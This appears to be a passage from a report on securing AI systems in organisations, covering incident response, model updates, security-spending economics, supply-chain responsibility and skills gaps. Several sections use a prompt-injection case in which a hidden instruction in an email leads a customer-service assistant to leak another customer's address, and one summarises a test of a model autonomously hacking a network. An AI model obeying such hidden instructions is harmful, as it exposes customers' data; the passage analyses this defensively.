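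Small firms may need an outside IT company for much of this. SC Media's *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses* (2026) reports that such companies are taking on more responsibility for AI risks, often without a clear framework. A firm could run a short exercise to test whether its IT company can cancel the credentials outside business hours.

After stopping the system, the firm would need to find out which email the assistant had read, which model had processed it, and what the assistant then did. If the logs record only the final reply, the firm may never find the cause. Only 43% of respondents in ISACA's poll were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

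### Why updating a model is different from patching software

Developers can usually trace a flaw in ordinary software to particular lines of code, correct them, and check that the flaw has gone. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and no single line of code makes it obey an instruction in an email. Developers can train the model further or put a filter around it, but they cannot confirm in the same way that the flaw has gone.

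Further training can also change behaviour unrelated to the flaw, as the fall in GPT-5 Mini's chat scores showed. Software patches can cause side effects too, but developers can read the changed code to see which parts of the program it affects. They have no comparable way to predict all the effects of changing a model's weights.

The firm depends on its supplier for these updates. If the supplier changes the model behind the API, the firm's earlier test results no longer describe the system it is running. The new model might resist prompt injection better but still misread the firm's instruction to send complaints to an employee. The firm may be able to stay on an older version while it tests the new one, but only until the supplier withdraws the older version. Staying on it too long could also mean missing security improvements.

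Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that continued access to old model versions had become a contractual concern for a company using agents to review code, because it needed them to reproduce past results. Running models on its own computers gave the company control over versions, but those models were somewhat less capable. The company might also need an old version after an incident, to repeat the attack on the model that had been running at the time.

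Limits that the customer database enforces still apply when the model changes, but the firm has to retest any instructions in the prompt. The firm could keep a set of test emails, including ordinary questions and requests for other people's records, and run them before each change. These tests could catch an update that has broken something, but they would not show how the model responds to a determined attacker.

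### Why old data stays behind

The firm might let the assistant search old emails by splitting them into short passages and storing each with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The assistant compares a new question with the embeddings and retrieves the passages that seem most relevant. If a customer asks the firm to delete their data, an employee may delete the record and the original emails but overlook the passages. The assistant could still quote from an email that the firm believes it has deleted.

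ComplexDiscovery warns that rules for keeping and deleting records often omit these passages and embeddings, as well as stored prompts, because organisations wrote the rules for document systems. Shadow AI makes the problem worse because the firm cannot delete customer emails from an employee's personal chatbot account if it does not know the account exists.

A firm may have to keep some prompts, outputs and records of an agent's actions because they can count as business records or as evidence in a legal case, so deleting everything would not be safe. It needs to decide how long to keep each type, and it cannot follow that decision without a list of where the copies are.

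Neglecting disposal rarely causes immediate trouble. An old dataset costs little to store, might be useful for training a later model, and does not interrupt anyone's work. Outside help is also limited, since more than a quarter of the AI security providers in DSIT's market survey offered nothing for this stage. The standard's disposal provisions apply only when an organisation transfers or retires a model or data. If the firm moves its customers to a new assistant but never formally retires the old one, nothing prompts it to delete the old data or cancel the credentials that can still open the customer database.

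## Does AI security pay for the organisation that must buy it?

Deleting old customer data takes staff time now but reduces losses only if a breach happens later. Most security controls involve a similar trade-off. A firm that looks only at its own finances will buy a control if it cuts the firm's expected losses by more than it costs.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model of this decision. In the model, a firm wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list, against one threat. The probability of an attack is *t*, and the loss from a successful attack is *λ*. The vulnerability, *v*, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. Gordon and Loeb write *L* for *t* × *λ*, so the expected loss is *vL*.

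If the firm spends an amount *z*, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from *v* to *S(z, v)*. The net benefit is:

[*v* − *S(z, v)*]*L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending for as long as another pound reduces the expected loss by more than a pound.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra pound spent on security lowers the risk by less than the one before, and that no amount of money removes it completely. They also assume that the firm can change only its vulnerability, not the threat or the size of the loss. Finally, they assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it considers a 5% chance of losing £200,000 as bad as a certain loss of £10,000.

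They then studied two families of curves for *S*, *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β* and *v*^(*αz* + 1), where *α* and *β* measure how much protection the money buys. In both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

This number can be derived from the second family, in which each pound spent removes the same share, *a*, of the remaining risk. The firm stops spending when the remaining expected loss has fallen to 1/*a*, because the next pound would save only a pound. Its spending as a fraction of the original expected loss, *vL*, is then ln(*y*)/*y*, where *y* is *a* × *vL*. This fraction is at most 1/e, or about 37%, and at that maximum another 37% of the original risk remains.

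### The sum for a 60-person firm

Suppose the firm with the customer-service assistant has a 5% chance each year of losing £200,000 to an attack through the assistant. Its expected loss is £10,000 a year, so its spending ceiling is about £3,700. How much it should spend below that ceiling depends on how well the controls work. The table uses the first family with *β* = 1 and assumes that the first £1,000 halves the risk.

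| Yearly spending | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| £1,000 | £5,000 | £6,000 |
| £2,200 | £3,125 | £5,325 |
| £5,000 | £1,667 | £6,667 |
| £10,000 | £909 | £10,909 |

The firm does best by spending about £2,200. Spending £10,000 would make it safer but leave it worse off than doing nothing.

With weaker controls, the best amount to spend can be zero. If halving the risk took £10,000 or more, even the first pound spent would reduce expected losses by no more than a pound. This could easily be true of a prompt-injection filter that a persistent attacker can get past. In the second family, extremely vulnerable information can also be too expensive to protect. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability is between roughly 10% and 70%.

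The model is less suited to controls that limit the damage from an attack. For example, letting the assistant open only the sender's record doesn't make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but the attacker gets much less. If £1,500 of a developer's time cut the potential loss from £200,000 to £50,000, the expected loss would fall by £7,500 a year, a better return than any in the table.

All these results depend on numbers that the firm has to guess. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to work out the probabilities. The ceiling would be about £740 if the yearly chance of the attack were 1%, and about £14,700 if it were 20%. A firm with a new assistant has no history of attacks to help it choose between these probabilities. A loss of £200,000 might put a 60-person firm out of business, so its owner could reasonably pay more than the ceiling to avoid it.

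### When the 37% ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applies to every curve that meets their assumptions. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov showed that it applies to a large range of curves. The ceiling holds if each extra pound removes the same share of the remaining risk as the pound before it, or a smaller share.

Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* describes curves for which the best amount to spend exceeds the ceiling. These curves represent threats that a firm can remove completely if it spends enough. Suppose a firm expects to lose £10,000, and that spending £10,000 would eliminate the risk while spending half of that would leave a quarter of it. On the curve Willemson used, the firm should spend about £5,000, or 50% of its expected loss. Willemson showed that a similar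 curve can meet all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions and, after relaxing one technical condition about the curve's smoothness, found cases in which the best amount was close to 100% of the expected loss.

Fixed costs are a more ordinary reason for exceeding the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has basic security and can add to it in small amounts, but a penetration test has a minimum price. In the table, spending £2,200 leaves the firm about £4,700 better off than spending nothing. It could also afford a set-up fee of up to £4,700, so its total spending could reach 69% of the expected loss. If the fee were any higher, the firm would be better off buying nothing.

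### What AI security services cost

In DSIT's market survey, 48 AI security providers estimated how much each of 236 services cost the average customer per year. By their estimates, 35% of the services were free and 37% cost £50,000 or more. Prices for software security were much lower, with 39% of services costing less than £5,000 and only 7% costing £50,000 or more.

A £50,000 service makes no sense if the 60-person firm's expected loss is £10,000. The service would fit under the 37% ceiling only if the expected loss were at least about £136,000, equivalent to a 68% chance each year of losing £200,000.

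DSIT nevertheless concludes that price is unlikely to be much of an obstacle for small developers of AI and software, because pricing is flexible and varied. It has some grounds for this. Many providers said their prices rise with the number of users or devices, so a small firm might pay far less than the average customer. Some of the most useful controls, such as database permissions, may not need a special product.

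But the survey does not establish the conclusion, because the researchers asked sellers about prices and did not ask small customers what they could afford. DSIT does not break the prices down by size of customer or say what the free services are. Some providers were still at the proof-of-concept stage and might later charge for services that were free. DSIT reports that no AI security provider cited cost as a reason for not offering a service, but that does not show whether cost stops customers from buying one.

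Free services also take up staff time. If an employee costs the firm £250 a day, its £3,700 ceiling pays for about 15 days of work a year. In that time, staff would have to write the threat model and incident plan, build the inventory, check the model provider and test the assistant. The firm could spread some of this work over several years, but staff time may still be a bigger obstacle than the price of any product.

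### How much a breach costs

Estimates of the cost of a breach differ widely. In DSIT's Breaches Survey, the median perceived cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack in the past year was £0 overall and £30 for medium and large businesses. IBM puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, which Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026) converts to £3.75 million.

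These figures describe different events. DSIT counts any breach or attack that a business identified. About half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing, and 19% reported a negative outcome such as lost money or data. IBM's study covers organisations that lost between 2,590 and 115,380 records in a breach, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Most UK businesses are also far smaller than the organisations that tend to suffer multimillion-dollar losses.

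The median and average loss can also differ greatly for the same set of events. If 95 out of 100 businesses lose nothing, four lose £4,000 and one loses £1 million, the median loss is £0 but the average is £10,160. The Gordon-Loeb model uses the average. DSIT reports that 5% of affected businesses put the cost at £4,000 or more, and that 5% of affected medium and large businesses put it at £10,000 or more. It also warns that a survey of this size may not fully capture rare and very expensive cyber crimes.

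Both sources have weaknesses. Businesses in the Breaches Survey may not know what an attack cost them, especially if the main cost was employees' time. ComplexDiscovery notes that IBM's costs are extrapolations, not figures from financial records.

Another estimate falls between the two. DSIT's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* puts the average cost of a "significant" attack on a business at almost £195,000, which adds up to £14.7 billion a year across the country. DSIT's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* explains that KPMG, the consultancy that produced the estimate, combined existing data because survey participants often know little about what attacks cost.

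Dividing the national total by the average implies about 75,000 significant attacks a year, equal to about 5% of the 1.4 million businesses that the Breaches Survey represents, though the two sources may not count businesses in the same way. The firm's assumed 5% chance of losing £200,000 is close to that national average, but the national figure covers attacks on all of a business's systems. If only a fifth of the risk came through the assistant, the expected loss would be £2,000 and the ceiling about £740.

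Breaches of AI systems may cost more than other breaches. ComplexDiscovery reports that prompt injection incidents in IBM's study cost $5.89 million on average, and model inversion incidents cost $6.07 million. But only 21% of the 602 organisations had an incident involving an AI model or application, so each average is probably based on few cases.

There is much less evidence on how much money AI security controls save. IBM found that identity and access management was associated with breach costs about $226,000 lower, or 4.5% of the average. A 4.5% saving on a £200,000 loss would be £9,000, which is worth only £450 a year if the chance of such a loss is 5% a year. This probably understates the benefit, because the study included only organisations that had suffered a breach, so it cannot show how many breaches access controls prevent. It also cannot show that the controls caused the lower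 costs, since organisations with good access controls may also be better at other aspects of security.

### Costs that fall on other people

If an attacker steals the firm's customer records, some of the harm falls on the customers, who may lose money to fraud. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Gordon and Loeb's model includes only the firm's own loss.

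Gordon and colleagues later added these wider losses to the model. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports their finding that the best level of security spending for society exceeds the best level for the firm by at most 37% of the expected loss to others. If a breach of the assistant would cost customers £300,000 and has a 5% chance of happening each year, their expected yearly loss is £15,000. This could justify up to £5,500 of extra spending, more than the firm's £3,700 ceiling. The firm has no direct financial reason to spend this extra money unless a breach would make it compensate the customers or lose their business.

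The security engineer Ross Anderson made a broader version of this argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), using cash machine fraud as one example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong, so American banks had a strong reason to prevent fraud. In Britain, customers generally had to prove that the bank was wrong, so banks could pass the losses on to them. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

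### Why the market does not reward secure products

Buyers could still put pressure on sellers by choosing the more secure product, but they often cannot tell which one that is. George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as the example. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then have less reason to sell, so the average quality falls. Anderson applied this argument to security products.

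Buyers find it particularly hard to compare the security of AI products. Two suppliers might both tell a firm that their assistants block 99% of prompt injections, although one tested its product on a fixed list of attacks and the other hired people to keep devising new ones. The first supplier's figure may mean little, because defences that pass fixed tests often fail against adaptive attacks. If the more thorough supplier charges £2,000 extra to cover its testing, the firm has little reason to pay, because it cannot see the difference. DSIT's 2024 survey also found that many customers do not expect AI companies to build in security features.

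Suppliers also gain from launching early. Anderson pointed out that software markets often favour the first product to attract many users, because other companies build on it and customers find it expensive to switch. A supplier may therefore do best to release a product quickly and improve its security after it has won a large market share. By then, customers may have built their own systems around the insecure version.

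The firm faces a smaller version of the same choice. If the assistant would save £4,000 a month in staff time, delaying its launch by three months for security testing would cost £12,000, more than the £10,000 yearly loss the testing is meant to reduce. Testing the assistant while employees still check its replies could avoid some of this cost.

### Why customers do not buy

AI security providers told DSIT that customers were fairly interested in their services. On a scale of one to ten, they rated this interest on average from 6.2 for deployment, maintenance and end of life to 7.2 for secure development. Providers that saw strong interest most often said it was because customers wanted to prevent data breaches.

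Providers that gave ratings of five or below offered three main explanations: customers did not see security as a priority, underestimated the likelihood or impact of a breach, or thought their existing measures were enough. Few providers answered this question, and they were describing their customers' motives. Because they sell security, they also have an interest in believing that customers who decline it have misjudged the risk.

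Some of those customers may have judged it correctly. A small business owner who expects the next attack to cost almost nothing is probably right, because the median cost is £0. The owner may still be underinsured against the rare attack that costs hundreds of thousands of pounds, but little of that risk comes from AI if the business uses AI only to draft advertisements.

Low demand also limits supply. Seven in ten AI security providers said that a substantial increase in demand would encourage them to offer more services. For now, customers have few standard products to choose from and often pay for bespoke work, which providers gave as one reason prices vary so much.

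### Whether cheaper attacks change the sum

AI is making some attacks much cheaper. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network without human help. The network's designers had followed good security practice and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, released earlier, had a median cost of $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

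The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so a criminal using the public version would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards may not keep this ability from criminals for long, since anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading models on cyber tasks in 2025 and that the gap later narrowed, but it cautions that they may not match the most recent advances as quickly.

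Low attack costs could make small firms worth attacking. An attacker with a one-in-five chance of making £1,000 from the firm's customer records would not hire an expert for several days, but might well spend £125 on computing. Gordon and Loeb's model cannot capture this directly, because it treats the threat as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. In the newer model, Gordon and Loeb's spending limit is too low for a broad range of vulnerabilities, and a defender may sensibly spend as much as the full potential loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original model to allow for attacks that come in clusters.

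Real attacks have begun to increase. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). After the institute published its test, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

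If cheaper attacks raised the firm's yearly risk from 5% to 15%, its spending ceiling would triple to about £11,000. But the higher ceiling would not necessarily justify spending more on controls specific to AI. The institute ran its test against an ordinary company network, and the NCSC said attackers were exploiting weaknesses that were not new. A filter that an automated attacker can defeat for a few pounds would be worth less than before. The firm might benefit more from installing updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login, which would also help protect the assistant.

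Organisations say they intend to spend more. In May 2026, the Ponemon Institute contacted the organisations in IBM's study again, and 456 of the 602 responded. Of the 356 respondents that had heard of recent advanced AI models, 85% planned to increase their security spending. In the original study, 64% had planned an increase after their breach.

IBM presents these figures as evidence that organisations are acting earlier, but ComplexDiscovery points out that they cover different groups. The 85% leaves out the 100 respondents that had not heard of the new models. If none of those 100 planned to spend more, the share among all respondents would be 66%, barely higher than before. The plans were also for security spending in general, so the results do not show how much, if any, will go towards protecting AI systems.

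## Who in an organisation and its supply chain is responsible for AI security?

After a firm decides to pay for a security control, someone must still set it up and maintain it. For an AI system, this work usually involves several departments and at least one outside supplier, each of which knows only part of the system.

### How tasks fall between departments

The table shows a plausible division of work in a company large enough to have separate departments. For each group, the last column gives a task that the group might assume belongs to someone else.

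| Group | Usual part in AI security | Task it may leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Data science | Chooses the model, writes prompts, tests the quality of answers | Testing how the model responds to an attacker |
| IT security | Manages accounts, monitors networks, handles incidents | Working out what the model might do with the text it reads |
| Legal | Negotiates contracts, checks data protection | Checking that the finished system handles data as agreed |
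| Procurement | Compares suppliers before a purchase | Reviewing a supplier again when it changes its model |
| Business unit | Decides what the system is for and uses it | Reassessing the risk when it asks for a new feature |

Suppose a supplier emails its customers that it will replace a model next month. The email goes to the person in procurement who signed the contract, and they file it because the price has not changed. Everyone has done their usual job, but the system is not retested because the data scientists, who would have retested it, do not know about the change.

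The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, tries to prevent this by making exactly one party accountable for each activity, even if others do the work. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) includes a template for a governance committee with an executive sponsor and five leads, for legal compliance, security, development, infrastructure and vendor management. Six people would be a tenth of the staff at the 60-person firm with the customer-service assistant. At a firm that size, one IT manager may do most of these jobs, and the more likely problem is that the manager has no time for some of them.

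Many organisations have not settled who is accountable for AI security. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals. In fewer than half of their organisations, the chief information security officer (CISO) or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not yet established accountability.

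Respondents whose organisations had not established who was accountable for AI security were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser suggests that many of these organisations have not made a deliberate decision about securing AI. But only about 40 respondents were in this group, and their organisations may be smaller or newer to AI, which could explain why they lacked both accountability and dedicated controls. These organisations may still have some protection, since respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had.

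Other surveys differ on who is in charge. SecurityBrief UK reports that security teams led the work on AI safeguards in 53% of organisations. Security Magazine, citing research by the vendor Acuvity AI, ranks CISOs fourth at 14.5%, behind chief information officers (29%), chief data officers (17%) and infrastructure teams (15%). These are different questions, because a security team can lead the work while another executive is accountable for the result. Respondents may also tend to name their own department.

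### What IBM's coordination figure shows

In IBM's 2026 study of breached organisations, only 19% reported that their AI governance and security teams coordinated their work. Governance teams typically write the rules for using AI, and security teams run many of the controls that enforce them. Without coordination, a governance team might ban staff from entering customer data into a chatbot that the security team has already approved for customer service.

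Respondents could choose several practices from a list. As ComplexDiscovery points out, if a respondent did not choose coordination, that does not show that the organisation deliberately kept the teams apart. The respondent might not have known that the teams met, or the same people might do both jobs. The other 81% therefore does not show how many organisations have divided teams.

Coordination was the least reported of the specific governance practices on the list, below adversarial testing at 25%. This ranking is somewhat better evidence than the percentage, because respondents could have overlooked any item. But they may forget an informal weekly conversation more easily than a product they bought, so the ranking may still understate coordination.

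If the 19% covers only organisations with a finished AI policy, as IBM's 2025 figures for individual controls do, it equals about 6% of the whole sample. Security Management reports that IBM suggests poor coordination could cause "blind spots, policy conflicts, and slower response times", but the 19% does not show whether organisations that coordinated had fewer or less expensive breaches.

In a survey of 57 security leaders, half reported a formal AI governance programme and 44% said they were in the early stages of writing a policy (Muncaster, 2026, *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*). Some gave both answers, so an organisation can have a "formal programme" before it has written the policy.

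### Leadership and the pressure to deploy

Senior managers are more likely to call cyber security important than to make a board member responsible for it. DSIT's Breaches Survey found that cyber security was a high priority for senior management in 72% of UK businesses, but only 31% had a board member responsible for it, up from 27% a year earlier. Among large businesses, 68% did. Only 39% of all businesses had assigned roles for responding to an incident. These results cover cyber security in general. A formal board role also means little in a business with three employees, where the owner decides almost everything.

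*AI risk is not just a technology problem* (Sandle, August 2026) reported on research under a headline saying that leadership mattered more than controls. The research appears to be a survey of 113 CISOs by Artico Search and IANS, which advises security leaders. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the main results.

CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of ten on average, while those with low-maturity programmes rated it at 7.8. IANS and Artico Search also compared CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next 24 months with those who were pessimistic.

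| What the CISO reported | Optimistic CISOs | Pessimistic CISOs |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership has a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| The organisation has clearly defined who owns AI governance | 74% | 40% |
| The CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |
| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

These results do not support the headline. Mature security programmes were associated with much lower ratings of present risk, which suggests that controls matter a great deal. Leadership was associated with confidence about the future, and IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* itself distinguishes such confidence from security.

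The survey also measured opinions, not incidents. The same person rated the organisation's leaders and its prospects, so an optimistic CISO might rate both highly. Even if the link is real, it could run in either direction. Good leadership might make CISOs confident, or a well-run security programme might help leaders understand AI risk better.

Organisations whose boards understand AI's security implications do not always have comprehensive governance. In a survey that Google commissioned, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) found that 55% of organisations with fully aware boards had it. The survey also offers some evidence against the concern that governance slows AI adoption. Of organisations with comprehensive policies, 46% reported early adoption of AI agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines. This difference may exist because companies with more money and staff do more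 of both.

Leaders can also push a system into use before it is ready. According to Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said the organisation overrode them to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. Trend Micro sells AI security products, so it benefits if companies worry about these risks. The 67% includes anyone who felt pressured, even if they refused.

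Rachel Jin, who heads Trend Micro's AI security business, concludes that organisations know about the risks but lack the conditions to manage them. The AI security providers in DSIT's market survey were more inclined to think customers underestimated the risks. Both could be true of the same company if its security manager recognises the risks but the executive who sets the launch date underestimates them.

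### Shared responsibility between companies

Cloud computing raised a similar question when companies first moved their systems to outside data centres. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes the resulting split, in which the cloud provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures its own data, accounts, settings and applications. The provider handles more of the security when it runs more of the system.

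AI adds at least one more party, because the company that trained the model may be different from the one that hosts it. CoSAI therefore divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. The firm built its own assistant on top of a bought model, so it is responsible for writing the assistant's prompts and designing its safeguards. If it had bought a ready-made assistant, the supplier would do that work.

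Responsibility for an agent's behaviour can shift after launch. When a person approves the agent's plans before it acts, CoSAI holds the application developer accountable. When the agent works alone and people handle only exceptions, the company that supplied the agent software shares that accountability. The firm could switch from the first arrangement to the second by changing a single setting, without changing its contract with the supplier.

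CoSAI does not fully follow its own rule that one party should be accountable. Its summary table marks many of the customer's duties as "shared", and two companies share accountability for the most independent agents. Sharing may be realistic, but the companies still have to agree on who does what.

### Who could have stopped a leaked address?

Suppose a stranger emails the firm's assistant with a hidden instruction to look up another customer. The assistant has access to the whole database, and its reply contains that customer's home address. CoSAI works through a very similar case, and the table shows how CoSAI's division of duties would apply to the firm.

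| Party | What it could have done | Effect on this leak |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to resist prompt injection and document its known weaknesses | Makes the leak less likely |
| Platform provider | Isolate the firm's system from those of other customers | None, because the address came from the firm's own database |
| Application developer | Restrict the assistant to the verified sender's record | Prevents the leak |
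| System operator | Decide which records the assistant may open, and prepare to stop it after an incident | Tells the developer what limit to set, and limits further leaks |

The only reliable protection in this case was a limit in the firm's own database, which the model provider could not see or change. As both developer and operator, the firm was best placed to prevent the leak, although the NCSC and CISA want providers to take responsibility for customers further down the supply chain. The provider still owed the firm an honest account of the model's weaknesses, because the firm might otherwise have trusted the model to refuse.

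Responsibility is harder to assign if the firm hired a contractor to build the assistant. CoSAI makes the firm accountable for defining which data the assistant may use, and the contractor accountable for access controls. If the firm never specifies a limit, the contractor may connect the whole database to make the demonstration go smoothly. After the leak, the contractor can argue that nobody asked for a limit, and the firm can argue that a competent developer would have added one. IBM Research's penetration testers found a similar misunderstanding at a chatbot platform, whose developers had left safeguards to their customers.

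CoSAI also makes the customer accountable for the state of user input, whichever type of service it buys. Taken literally, this would make a customer whose AI assistant reads email accountable for the text of a stranger's message, although no filter can reliably find every hidden instruction in it. It would be more reasonable to hold the customer accountable for what the assistant can do after reading the message.

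### What contracts and supplier reviews cover

The framework assigns accountability but leaves liability to laws and contracts. Standard terms for online services usually make the supplier responsible for securing the service, and the customer responsible for how they use it and what they connect to it. The terms also commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees. If the firm pays £300 a month for its model, the cap would be £3,600, less than 2% of a £200,000 loss. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a 60-person firm usually has to accept the standard ones.

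Customers are likely to hold the company they dealt with responsible. CoSAI cites Air Canada, which had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot gave an answer that contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, but if someone had, the customer would still have been dealing with Air Canada.

The firm can look for these gaps by reviewing the supplier before it signs a contract. CoSAI lists the minimum evidence a customer should ask for. A model provider should supply documentation of the model and its training data, the results of bias and adversarial tests, and a list of software components. A platform provider should supply an independent security audit, a summary of its penetration tests and its commitments on handling incidents. Heimdal, a security vendor, advises organisations to review AI services, including the contract terms on handling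 data, as they would any other critical supplier.

Few UK businesses review the risks even from ordinary suppliers. Only 15% formally review their immediate suppliers, and 6% look at their wider supply chain, according to DSIT. The wider chain matters for AI because a company that sells a chatbot may depend on another company's model, and a review of the seller alone could miss a weakness in the model. ComplexDiscovery reports that, of the 30 factors in IBM's 2026 study, supply chain breaches were associated with the largest increase in costs, $227,250 above the average, though this does not show that reviewing suppliers would have saved the money.

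### A central team or product teams?

A larger company can assign AI security to a central team or to the product teams that build each system. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argues for central leadership, saying that security leaders have technical knowledge, experience managing risk and a view across departments. IANS sells services to those leaders, but the argument is somewhat persuasive. A central team can notice that three departments have given their agents access to the same customer database, and it can share scarce expertise among them.

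The main weakness of central review is delay. If 40 product teams each request one change a month and each review takes a day, the central team needs two full-time reviewers just for these requests. Staff who tire of waiting may bypass the team. Michael Isensee of the consultancy KPMG warns that many companies still see the CISO as an obstacle, so projects go ahead "in the shadows".

Product teams know when they have changed a prompt or added a permission, so they can check the effect at once. IBM's study offers some support for having them do these checks. ComplexDiscovery reports that DevSecOps, which builds security into the everyday work of developing and running software, had the largest association with lower breach costs, at $253,805 below the average. But organisations that use DevSecOps may also be better run in other ways. Product teams also have launch dates to meet and may judge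 their own systems leniently.

No published study appears to compare the two arrangements for AI security. It looks most sensible to combine them, with a central team setting the rules and supplying ready-made controls, such as a database connection that enforces access limits, and each product team naming an owner for its own system. Deloitte also recommends named owners and clear decision rights, because AI risks extend beyond the security department. Zeltser advises organisations that spread the work to assign an owner to each protective activity for each type of AI asset, so that no activity is left without someone responsible for it.

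The 60-person firm has no product teams to choose between, but it can still give two decisions to different people. The customer-service manager could decide what the assistant needs to do, and the IT manager could control its database account and approve any new permission. The IT manager would also need a deputy, since a supplier may change its model while the manager is on holiday.

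## Do the people who build and defend AI systems have the skills?

Putting an IT manager in charge of an AI system's permissions works only if the manager, or someone they can ask, knows how to limit those permissions. Securing an AI system takes knowledge of machine learning, security engineering and the particular business. The table shows how the 60-person firm would use each kind of knowledge to stop its customer-service assistant from leaking an address.

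| Knowledge | What the firm would use it for | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Judging how the model might respond to instructions hidden in an email | Relying on a line in the prompt that tells the model to ignore them |
| Security engineering | Restricting the assistant's database account and managing its credentials | Giving the assistant an account that can open every record |
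| The business | Deciding whether colleagues at a client company may see each other's invoices | Setting a limit that blocks ordinary requests or allows improper ones |

Few people have all the skills needed to build and defend an AI system. A data scientist may never have managed a database account, and a security engineer may never have trained a model. A customer-service manager knows which requests are normal but has probably done neither.

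### What practitioners knew before language models spread

Four studies from 2020 to 2023 examined what practitioners knew about attacks on machine learning. The studies are dated because most of the participants worked with older kinds of model, but they explain how the skills gap arose.

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews conducted for Microsoft at 28 organisations. Each organisation was represented by a developer of machine-learning models and someone responsible for security, who in smaller organisations could be the same person. Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to protect their systems. Many security analysts assumed that well-known software libraries such as TensorFlow were already secure against these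 attacks. All 28 organisations called AI security important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity companies, so organisations in general probably knew even less.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022). They asked each person to draw how a machine-learning project worked and then mark where an attacker might strike. Participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. When asked about backdoors, which an attacker can plant by poisoning training data, one participant talked about malicious software libraries. That confusion could lead a company to check its software but not its data. Some participants already had people reviewing their data for other reasons, which makes poisoning harder.

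Few people in one survey combined the different kinds of expertise. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Of these, 82% claimed knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% claimed knowledge of security, and about 30% claimed both. Only 17.3% also claimed knowledge of the security of machine learning. These figures may be too high, because participants rated themselves and the researchers recruited some of them from an online community for a tool that tests models against attack. A few people also declined to take part because they felt they knew too little.

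Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, looked for the reasons behind this lack of knowledge. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, mainly recruited through a freelancing website. They left security out of the job advert to avoid attracting people with a particular interest in it. Nearly half of the participants did not know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

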